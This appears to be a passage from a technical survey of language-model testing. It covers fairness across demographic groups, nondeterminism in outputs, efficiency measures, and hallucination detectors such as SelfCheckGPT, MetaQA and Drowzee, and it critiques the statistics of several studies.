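The same problem affects the claim that CAFFE finds up to 60% more violations than METAL. METAL compares sentiment and toxicity labels, while CAFFE scores the wording of responses, so a higher rate doesn't show that CAFFE finds more unfairness. Some of CAFFE's paired prompts also call for different answers. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and a well-informed answer might discuss prejudice in only one case.

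### Fairness in retrieval systems

Many applications search a collection of documents and give the model the most relevant passages along with the user's request. A demographic detail can therefore affect the output by changing what the search returns or how the model responds. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) tested for both effects in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

One study added each of 21 demographic descriptions to 100 texts from METAL's sentiment data, making 2,100 tests for each of three small models. For each text, the system retrieved four online comments from a collection in which people had marked some as toxic. In 28.52% of tests, adding the description changed the number of toxic comments retrieved. The final sentiment label changed in 17.95% of tests for Mistral 7B, 30.19% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33% for Nemotron 8B.

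Oliveira and colleagues conclude that race causes the most bias, because it accounted for 47% of the changes in retrieval. But their descriptions cover the same four attributes as METAL's 21, of which ten concern race. If the lists are the same, race also accounts for 48% of the tests, and the ranking changes:

| Attribute | Share of tests | Share of changes in retrieval | Changes per 100 tests |
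|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 48% | 47% | 28 |
| Sexual orientation | 24% | 29% | 35 |
| Gender | 14% | 13% | 27 |
| Age | 14% | 8% | 16 |

On this count, descriptions of sexual orientation disturbed the search most often, and race was close to the average.

The imbalance also weakens their conclusion that retrieval is the main cause of the final violations. They infer this because the attributes contributed in similar proportions at both stages, but the unequal number of descriptions for each attribute would produce much the same pattern. Keeping the retrieved comments fixed while changing the description would separate the effect of retrieval from the direct effect of the description. Like METAL's fairness tests, the experiment lacked a neutral description for comparison.

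### Fairness in criminal sentencing

The hiring example shows why a tester needs to know both how often decisions change and whether they change in a consistent direction. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, measured both. They started with 1,100 Chinese judicial documents, changed one fact at a time, and asked 16 models for a sentence. The facts cover 65 characteristics, which Hu and colleagues sort in two ways:

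| | Demographic | Not demographic |
|---|---|---|
| Substance of the case | Defendant's sex, ethnicity or education | Time and place of the crime |
| Court procedure | Judge's age, defence lawyer's gender | Level of the court, whether the trial is broadcast |

Their measure of inconsistency is the share of documents in which the sentence changes. To measure bias, they fit a regression of this form:

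ln(sentence + 1) = document effect + α × changed fact + error

The prison sentence is measured in months. The document effect accounts for everything else about the case, so α is the average shift due to the changed fact. For a long sentence, an α of 0.1 means about 10% more prison time. If changing the defendant's sex lengthened half the sentences by 10% and shortened the rest by a similar proportion, inconsistency would be 100% but α would be close to zero.

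Testing many facts produces some apparent biases by chance. With 96 comparisons and a significance threshold of 0.1, about ten should look biased even if none is. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether each model had more significant results than chance would explain. With the temperature at zero, 14 of 15 models did. Demographic facts showed much more bias than the others, and procedural facts slightly more than substantive ones.

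The level of the court was among the characteristics that produced the most bias, though it does not describe what the defendant did. Higher courts usually handle more serious crimes, so models may have learned to associate them with longer sentences. Where a defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration tended to receive longer ones. Both patterns match earlier research on human courts.

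Average inconsistency was substantial. Hu and colleagues give it as both "over 15%" and "around 18%". Models with more inconsistency had fewer significant biases, perhaps because random variation hid them. Ranking the models by how rarely their answers changed would therefore tend to favour those with more systematic bias.

A third measure compares how far predictions are from the real sentence for each group. If the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, a model that predicts 100 for men and 200 for women is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both. All the models did the task badly, with predictions that were off from the judges' sentences by about 65 months on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

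### When equal outputs are wrong

Hu and colleagues excluded some crimes for which a changed fact was legally relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, can matter in a bribery case, so a different sentence would not necessarily be unfair. Any relation that requires equal outputs has the same problem. Advice on routine breast screening should depend on a patient's sex and age, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would pass a counterfactual test but give some people bad advice.

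Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected cases where differences between groups are relevant. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They call the ability to recognise relevant differences "difference awareness". One of their examples is that the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men but not women.

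They built eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as when US law allows an employer to consider religion. The other four concern values, such as which of two stereotypes would be more harmful to assume. The answers give two scores:

DiffAware = A / N

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

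N is the number of questions that call for treating the groups differently, and A is the number of those on which the model picks the right group. W is the number of times it picks a group when it should have treated both alike. A model that never distinguishes between groups has a DiffAware of 0. A model that always distinguishes between them, and picks the right group whenever there is one, has a DiffAware of 1, but with 1,000 questions of each type, its CtxtAware is 1,000 / 2,000, or 0.5.

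GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but seldom exceeded 0.75 on either new measure. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their DiffAware scores. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

The questions about values are open to dispute. One set asks whether more effort should go into recruiting Black or White Americans into particular occupations, and the answers marked correct favour affirmative action for underrepresented groups. A low score may reflect a different view of affirmative action rather than ignorance of the disparity. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging scores across the eight sets.

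Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer another explanation for the low scores. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. To test this, they first asked a model whether a question called for equal or different treatment, then had it answer with that verdict in view. This procedure gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 pairings of ten models with the four sets about values.

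The improvement is weaker evidence than it appears. Half the questions called for different treatment, but Llama 3 8B gave that verdict for at least 98.9% of all questions in every set. Any method that makes a model distinguish between groups more often can raise DiffAware, and Wang and colleagues had already found that prompts could do so while lowering CtxtAware. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' verdicts with correct ones, and then with deliberately wrong ones. In two of the four sets, this made little difference to the final answers, so the models can't have relied much on the first step there.

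Evidence from inside the models better supports the idea that they default to equal treatment. Zhang and colleagues identified groups of neurons associated with each principle in seven open models. In six of the seven, the equality neurons were the more active group in over 70% of cases when the model answered normally.

Tests of a stronger model suggest that the default varies by subject. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports GPT-5.5's lowest and highest scores across 22 versions of the prompt. The table shows six of the eight sets:

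| Subject | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|
| US law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Who is overrepresented in an occupation | 0.85–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Which assumption is more harmful | 0.14–0.40 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Which statement is more harmful | 0.26–0.55 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.95–0.99 |

On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5 rarely distinguished between groups, but when it did, it was almost always right, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation would predict. On occupations, by contrast, it often named a group as overrepresented when neither was. The wording of the prompt also affected the results, changing DiffAware by about 0.3 for harmful statements.

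A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was just as uneven in the first step of the procedure Zhang and colleagues used. It classified 97% of the questions on affirmative action as calling for different treatment, but only 11% of those on cultural appropriation. The correct figure for both was 50%.

An equality relation is therefore valid only if the changed attribute does not affect the right answer. Otherwise, the test raises a false alarm when a model correctly distinguishes between groups, and passes a model that wrongly treats them alike. Someone has to check this condition for each combination of task and attribute, and sometimes for each input, as Hu and colleagues did for particular crimes.

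In the remaining cases, the tester needs to specify which answer belongs to which group, and so needs at least a partial answer key. If the test only required different outputs, a model that answered that the US draft applied to women but not men would pass. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scores 698 questions that require equal treatment separately from 1,121 that require different treatment.

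### Stated and implied identities

Test prompts often name a group, as in "asked by an elderly person", whereas real users more often reveal their identity indirectly, through a name, a dialect or a detail about their lives. Results for stated identities poorly predict results for implied ones. In the Meta-Fair experiment, the judge flagged 42% of tests that attached a group to the person in the question, 29% of those that put the group into a scenario, such as a Muslim-owned company, and 14% of those that used names.

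These rates aren't strictly comparable because the questions differed, and the names covered only gender and religion. But the order of the models changed too. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the third-highest rate of the 11 models when the prompt stated the group and the lowest when it used names. Across models, the rank correlation between the two rates was only about 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order.

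Test results may depend more on whom the demographic group describes than on whether the prompt names the group. Meta-Fair's lowest rate for free-text answers, 7%, came from a relation borrowed from METAL, in which the prompt states the group of the person asking. Romero-Arjona and colleagues attribute the low rate to the "implicit" reference, but a phrase such as "an agender person" is explicit. A more likely reason is that the asker's identity has little to do with a question about, say, reducing stress.

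Names changed models' shortlists in the hiring study by Seshadri and colleagues, so low rates for names should not reassure an employer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* measures the effects of names and explicit descriptions separately, which is safer.

### Groups, tasks and cultures with few tests

Combinations of groups are hard to cover because each added attribute multiplies their number. Testing METAL's 21 descriptions one at a time takes 21 follow-up inputs per text, but testing every combination of gender, age, race and sexual orientation takes 3 × 3 × 10 × 5 = 450.

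Averages for each race and each gender can hide bias against a combination of the two. If a model shortlists 60% of Black men and of White women but 40% of Black women and of White men, and the four groups are equally large, the rate is 50% for each race and each gender. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced metamorphic relations for such combinations because METAL had none. GenFair has the same aim, but Srinivasan and Abdel acknowledge that its tests still provide limited coverage of rare combinations.

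The range of tasks is also narrow. GenFair compares only the tone of answers, and Oliveira and colleagues tested only sentiment. Wang and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and included no medical reasons for treating groups differently, although medicine is one of the clearest sources of such reasons. Zheng and colleagues do cite metamorphic fairness tests of image generators, which extend the method beyond text.

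Most of the groups and norms come from the United States. Oliveira and colleagues used English texts and North American categories. Four of the eight sets by Wang and colleagues explicitly concern the United States, and the researchers expect the other four to reflect Western values. For gender, Meta-Fair uses the most common American names of the past century. The fairness benchmarks in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* compare only Black people with White people and women with men.

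Different societies discriminate on different grounds, so translating these prompts would not be enough to test fairness elsewhere. Neither Meta-Fair nor CAFFE has a separate category for caste or for rural household registration, which lengthened criminal sentences in the study by Hu and colleagues.

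## Tests of repeatability and response time

In tests of wording and fairness, testers usually assume that the change in the input caused any difference between the outputs. This is true only if an unchanged input always produces the same output, which most language models do not guarantee. To know how much of a violation rate comes from changing the input, a tester must first measure how much the outputs vary when the input stays the same.

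### Why the same input gives different outputs

The most familiar cause is random sampling. A model writes one token at a time, and scores every candidate for the next one. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula that turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

Here yᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the more likely token's probability to 69%, and this approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so its output should never vary.

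The output often varies anyway because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

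Even with random sampling turned off, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because of batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Other people's traffic can therefore change the rounding in the calculations behind a user's answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. A common earlier explanation was that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical.

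Such small differences change the output only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to his place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 1,000 replies included 80 distinct versions.

Longer outputs contain more near-ties between candidate tokens, so they are more likely to diverge. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of diverging, about 1% of ten-token answers would differ from the original, compared with 63% of 1,000-token answers. For models that sample at random, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly reports that rounding matters for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

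Hardware can also change a model's output. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge whether documents met regulatory requirements. Switching to a different type of Nvidia processor changed 30 of 650 labels, although the prompts were identical. Two machines with the new processor produced identical results.

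The model behind a name can also change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, use that term for changes in behaviour that a provider does not publicly link to a named version and date. All nine providers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of the version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a 2025 monitoring study, found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of services.

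*Dating the Model* (2026) found that a model's outputs could change with the current date, which some systems insert into the model's hidden instructions. With the date fixed, repeated runs gave identical results.

### How much outputs vary in practice

Atil and colleagues ran five models from 2023 and 2024 ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero. They measured the share of questions for which all ten runs gave the same answer, and the share for which all ten gave exactly the same text. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's shares were 99.6% and 36.8% on a set of logic puzzles, but 50% and 0% on college mathematics. Results would therefore vary much less for an application that needs only the chosen option than for one that stores the full reply.

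Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. The study also reports much larger gaps, such as 75% versus 3% for Mixtral on college mathematics, but these compare hypothetical best and worst scores. The best score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs answered it correctly, and the worst score only if all ten did. Mixtral may therefore not have scored near 75% or 3% in any single run.

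Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven newer commercial models, each through two services, five times a day for two days. He requested temperature zero wherever the service accepted it, but eight of the 14 combinations of model and service rejected the setting, Google's four ignored it, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 used it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the setting, so many models can no longer be tested at temperature zero.

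The table shows how many of the 70 prompts had at least one difference across the five runs on the first day:

| Model and service | Label | Cited passages | Full output | Chance that two runs differ in label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 4.6% |
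| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 | 13.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cited different passages as evidence between runs for 23 prompts but changed its label for only 11, so a test that compared only labels would miss much of the variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent through Amazon's service than through Anthropic's own. Chance could explain the difference in its labels, but almost certainly not the difference in its full outputs.

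Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but one or two labels changed between days, depending on the service. Testing on a single day would have missed these changes. With reasoning turned down, labels changed more often in seven of the eight combinations that allowed it.

A zero in the table is weak evidence of stability. If a model had a 45% chance of changing from its usual answer on each run, five runs would still all give that answer about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, five identical runs therefore rule out only a rate of change above about 45% for that prompt. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 identical runs.

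### Removing the variation

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, have since added modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang. Suzuki sent requests from eight senders at once to a vLLM server running Gemma 4 31B. With the mode off, the output varied for 58 of 70 prompts. With it on, none varied, and the run took 18% longer. (His employer sells a deterministic system for assessing documents, so he had an interest in this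 result.)

The slowdown can be much greater for large models spread over several processors. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes took up to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their method, which keeps more of the fast calculations, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. In a commercial service, the slowdown can also affect other customers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed the deterministic mode cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

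The modes do not always work, either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler always produce bit-for-bit identical scores and tokens. They varied the batch, the way long prompts were split, and whether earlier calculations were reused. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. Many of these failures may be harmless, because a slightly different score changes the text only when the top tokens' scores are nearly tied.

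### When variation is a fault

Variation is a fault when people need one answer they can rely on or check later, such as a student's grade. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had models grade the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time, but GPT-5 did so for only three, and its totals for one student differed by five points.

Variation is useful when someone wants several ideas for a story, or when developers train a model by having it try different solutions to a problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that deterministic output is itself harmful. Disagreement between runs can also indicate that a model is uncertain of an answer, and forcing the runs to agree hides that uncertainty.

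A system can offer both variety and repeatability. In the version of SGLang that LMSYS describes, a user can supply a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The same input and seed give the same output even above temperature zero, while different seeds can give different outputs. A tester can therefore run a prompt several times with the same seed to check repeatability, and change the seed to check variety.

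Testing at temperature zero can also misrepresent a model that people use at a higher setting. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly at temperature 1, and the correct answer is always its most likely one. It would score about 60% in normal use but 100% at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites the researcher Miller's warning about this kind of bias. Miller also warns that lowering the temperature can turn random variation within each question into differences between questions, which repeated runs would not average out.

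### The excess violation rate

Random variation makes a model look less robust than it is. The excess violation rate corrects for this by subtracting the rate for repeated runs of the unchanged input:

excess violation rate = violation rate for perturbed pairs − violation rate for repeated pairs

Suppose a paraphrase changes the answer in 35% of pairs, but running the original text twice changes it in 30%. The difference is only 5 percentage points, so most of the changes would have occurred without the paraphrase. The same subtraction reduces the 17% that Cho and colleagues found for paraphrases to about 7 percentage points.

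The excess can understate the effect of a perturbation, because some pairs that the perturbation would change also change at random. If the two causes are independent and either is enough to change the answer, the perturbation changes a fraction e of the remaining 70%. Then 0.30 + 0.70e = 0.35, so e is about 7%.

Some perturbations have a large effect even after subtracting the variation that occurs with repeated inputs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the share of outputs that were distinct at temperature zero. For GPT-4o mini, the share was 24% with repeated inputs and 57% with perturbed ones, a difference of 33 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 9% and 27%, a difference of 18 points. Any change of wording made an output distinct, so these shares are not violation rates.

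Random variation can also make a model pass tests of relations that require a different output. If a model ignores an added negation but changes its answer at random in 30% of pairs, it passes 30% of the negation tests by luck. The tester should check whether the answer changes more often when the negation is added than when the original prompt is repeated.

#### Matching the two rates

The subtraction works only if the tester measures both rates in the same way. Suzuki found that Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label at least once in five runs for 16% of prompts, but that any two runs differed only 8.1% of the time. The second figure is the right baseline for a test that compares one original output with one perturbed output. The tester should also alternate between pairs of repeated runs and pairs of original and perturbed runs, so that an unannounced update or a period of heavy use affects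 both equally.

In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times, then asked five reworded versions of each question 30 times. GPT-5's answers appeared more similar across rewordings than across repeats of the same question, but this strange result seems to come from using different measures for the two comparisons.

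Averaging probably explains why GPT-5 appeared more consistent across rewordings than across repeats. The researchers compared individual answers for repeats, but for rewordings they first averaged the 30 answers to each version, which removed most of the random variation. If individual answers to one question have a similarity of 0.9, the averages of two separate sets of 30 would have a similarity of about 0.996, even with identical wording. The result therefore does not show that rewording made GPT-5 more consistent.

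#### How many pairs a test needs

Small differences take many tests to detect. The usual approximation for the number of pairs in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, at 5%. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, at 80%. For rates of 35% and 30%, n is about 1,370, so the test needs about 2,740 pairs, or 5,480 runs if no two pairs share an output.

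With 100 pairs in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point excess would be about 13 points, so the result would be almost useless. With 1,370 pairs in each group, it would be about 3.5 points. Larger effects are much easier to detect, and telling 50% from 30% takes only about 90 pairs in each group.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but ten perturbed versions of one review are not, because a review that is hard to classify may cause violations in most of them. If the results for versions of the same text have a correlation of 0.2, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 3,800 pairs in each group. Using the same source texts for the perturbed and repeated pairs can reduce this number if the analysis accounts for the matching.

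A deterministic system reduces the baseline to zero, but not every remaining violation is important. When the top two answers are nearly tied, almost any change can reverse their order, as switching processors did for 30 of Suzuki's 650 labels. A tester can estimate how often this happens by deliberately varying the seed or the hardware and using those results as the baseline.

### Efficiency as a testable attribute

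Efficiency tests compare the resources a model uses for inputs that should need about the same amount of work. The resource can be time, tokens or money, and the relation can be a limit on the ratio:

C(x₂) / C(x₁) ≤ 1 + α

C is the resource used and α is the tolerated increase. If α is 0.5 and the source input takes 400 tokens, the follow-up input may take up to 600. A ratio suits outputs of different lengths better than a fixed limit, since two extra seconds matter more for a one-word label than for a long report.

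The gap between two models can depend on which of the three resources is measured. In the grading experiment in *Beyond Unit Tests*, five runs cost $12.07 and took about 7 minutes with GPT-4.1, while five runs with GPT-5 cost $18.12 and took about 26 minutes. GPT-5 therefore cost 1.5 times as much but took almost four times as long. The cost also depends on the provider's prices, which can change while the model stays the same.

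Response time is the hardest to interpret because it includes the wait for a free server and the speed at which that server runs. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens. On a quiet server, with a wait of 0.4 seconds and 0.02 seconds per token, the reply takes 10.4 seconds. On a busy one, with a wait of 3 seconds and 0.03 seconds per token, it takes 18 seconds. The test would show a 73% slowdown even though the model did the same work. This problem affected METAL's timing comparison.

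Token counts are steadier than response times because queues and processor speeds do not affect them directly, but they still vary between runs, especially for agents that work in several steps. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that the largest count for an identical set-up was 1.19 times the smallest in one case and 3.6 times in another. An efficiency test therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs too. Token counts are also hard to compare across models because models divide text into tokens differently. The counts should include hidden reasoning tokens.

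Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, make efficiency tests more important. *OverThink*, a study of slowdown attacks first released in 2025, shows that some inputs make these models generate far more tokens than the task requires. The user pays for the extra tokens and waits longer, and other users may wait longer too. If the answer stays the same, the model still passes an ordinary robustness test.

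Models also do unnecessary work on ordinary inputs. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) calculated that, in five models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the earliest step at which the model had reached its final answer. Not all of these tokens were necessarily wasted, since some may have gone to checks that could have found a mistake. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, for very little gain.

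How long a model reasons may depend on how a question reads at first sight. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The First Impression Problem* that models tend to reason excessively when their initial guess conflicts with what they later work out. Two versions of a problem with the same solution could therefore take different numbers of tokens to solve if one of them suggests a wrong answer, and a metamorphic test could detect this by comparing token counts.

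General test suites seldom cover efficiency, as the counts of benchmarks and studies showed. HELM and METAL do, but METAL's only measure of efficiency is response time.

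## Tests of factuality, calibration, explanations and privacy

A model can give the same answer across rewordings of a question, groups of users and repeated runs, and still be wrong. It can also overstate its confidence, give reasons that did not influence its answer, or reveal private information. Comparing outputs cannot establish whether a model does any of these things, which is why Hyun and colleagues left explainability and privacy out of METAL. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed studies in which language models help judge whether software works correctly. They recommend asking what one could cite as evidence for any such oracle's verdict. In most metamorphic tests, the tester can cite only the model's other outputs.

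### Factuality: comparing a model with itself

Some tests of factuality use no outside evidence. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model that has learned about a subject will state the same facts each time, while invented details will vary. The method generates one main answer and then 20 more at a high temperature. In the most accurate version, a language model checks whether each of the 20 samples supports each sentence of the main answer. A sentence's score is the share of samples that do not support it, so a sentence giving a birthplace that only five samples support scores 0.75. Because the input never changes, SelfCheckGPT is a repeatability test used to assess factuality.

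To evaluate SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 at finding inaccurate sentences, on a measure that summarises precision (the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate) across all flagging thresholds. Random flagging would have scored 73.0, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. On the harder task of finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were not invented throughout, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, against 29.7 for random flagging.

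Manakul and colleagues also tested outside evidence by replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score on the harder task rose to 65.3, and the correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, which looks for contradictions rather than variation in a model's answers. The model gives a short answer, then writes several paraphrases and several negations of it. In separate requests, the same model judges whether each statement is true. If the original answer is true, the model should accept the paraphrases and reject the negations. Each unexpected verdict counts as 1 and each "not sure" as 0.5, and MetaQA flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

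In one example, a model repeated the myth that people use about 10% of their brains. Its other sampled answers were mostly consistent with this one, so SelfCheckGPT gave it a hallucination score of only 0.2. MetaQA gave it 0.75 because the model labelled several paraphrases of the myth false when asked to judge them. MetaQA's score would have been higher without a faulty negation, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", which restates the myth. The model correctly labelled this statement false, but MetaQA counted that as support for the original answer.

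Yang and colleagues tested four models on 1,582 questions. Averaged over three datasets, MetaQA caught 50% of GPT-4o's false answers and SelfCheckGPT caught 31%. About 70% of the answers MetaQA flagged were false, and the rest were false alarms. MetaQA also used about 15 times as many tokens as asking the question alone.

The comparison may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which depends on variation between samples. Yang and colleagues say they set the temperature to 0.1 in all experiments, but they also say SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. Manakul and colleagues used 1.0.

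Measuring either method requires an answer key, which can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues had to update 238 of the 817 entries in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For example, the accepted answers to a question about cities rainier than Seattle had left out Chicago and Dallas.

### False answers that never vary

MetaQA detects a false statement only if the model contradicts itself. A model that accepts every paraphrase of a false statement and rejects every negation gets a score of 0, as it would for a true statement.

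Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats. They call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original answer. In two model families from 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that pattern holds for newer models, consistency tests will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

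Tan and colleagues then compared several ways of detecting errors, using four models and two sets of questions. The figures below are the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Detector | What the tester needs | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning between samples | Outputs | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
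| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | Probability of the reply "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | Internal states and labelled answers | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | Both models' internal states and labelled answers | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

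Measuring variation between samples worked poorly partly because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. But the other detectors also did worse on them, including those that used the model's internal states.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The second model's internal states can also be useful alone. In one test on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a classifier that used only Llama 3.1 70B's internal states as it processed the answers scored 0.87, while one that used Qwen's own scored 0.83. A tester could therefore try this method on a commercial model whose internals are secret, but would still need labelled answers to train the classifier.

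### Questions derived from known facts

A database of facts gives the tester something outside the model to point to. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, collected about 1.6 million facts from Wikidata, a structured companion to Wikipedia, and derived new facts from them by logical rules. One of the rules is:

located_in(a, b) and located_in(b, c) ⇒ located_in(a, c)

If the database places a writer in Kyoto and Kyoto in Japan, the rule places the writer in Japan. Other rules negate a relation, reverse it (if A influenced B, then B was influenced by A) or chain several steps together. Drowzee turns a derived fact into a question whose answer is yes, and can also produce an opposite question whose answer is no, so it generates the correct answers along with the questions. A later version, *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025),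 adds rules about time.

The model has to answer yes, no or "I don't know" and list the facts it relied on, which Drowzee compares with the known ones. This can catch errors that checking only the yes-or-no answer would miss. For example, Llama 2 7B correctly answered that General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. But its reasons included that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in Chechnya, and it made up news sources to support these claims.

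Six models from 2023 had error rates ranging from 24.7% (GPT-4) to 59.8% on 7,200 questions. Li and colleagues counted refusals as correct because they considered admitting ignorance honest, so a model that refused every question would have an error rate of zero. They attribute about half the errors to faulty reasoning rather than false facts, but they used GPT-4 to classify the errors, and it was right in only about 71% of a sample that people checked.

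Comparing reasons can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues divide the number of relations that appear in both the model's reasons and the expected ones by the number that appear in either, and require a result of at least 0.8. If the model gives the three expected relations and two other true ones, the result is 3/5, or 0.6, and the test counts a correct answer as an error. Li and colleagues report no misclassifications among the 270 responses they used to set the threshold, but that sample is small compared with the full experiment.

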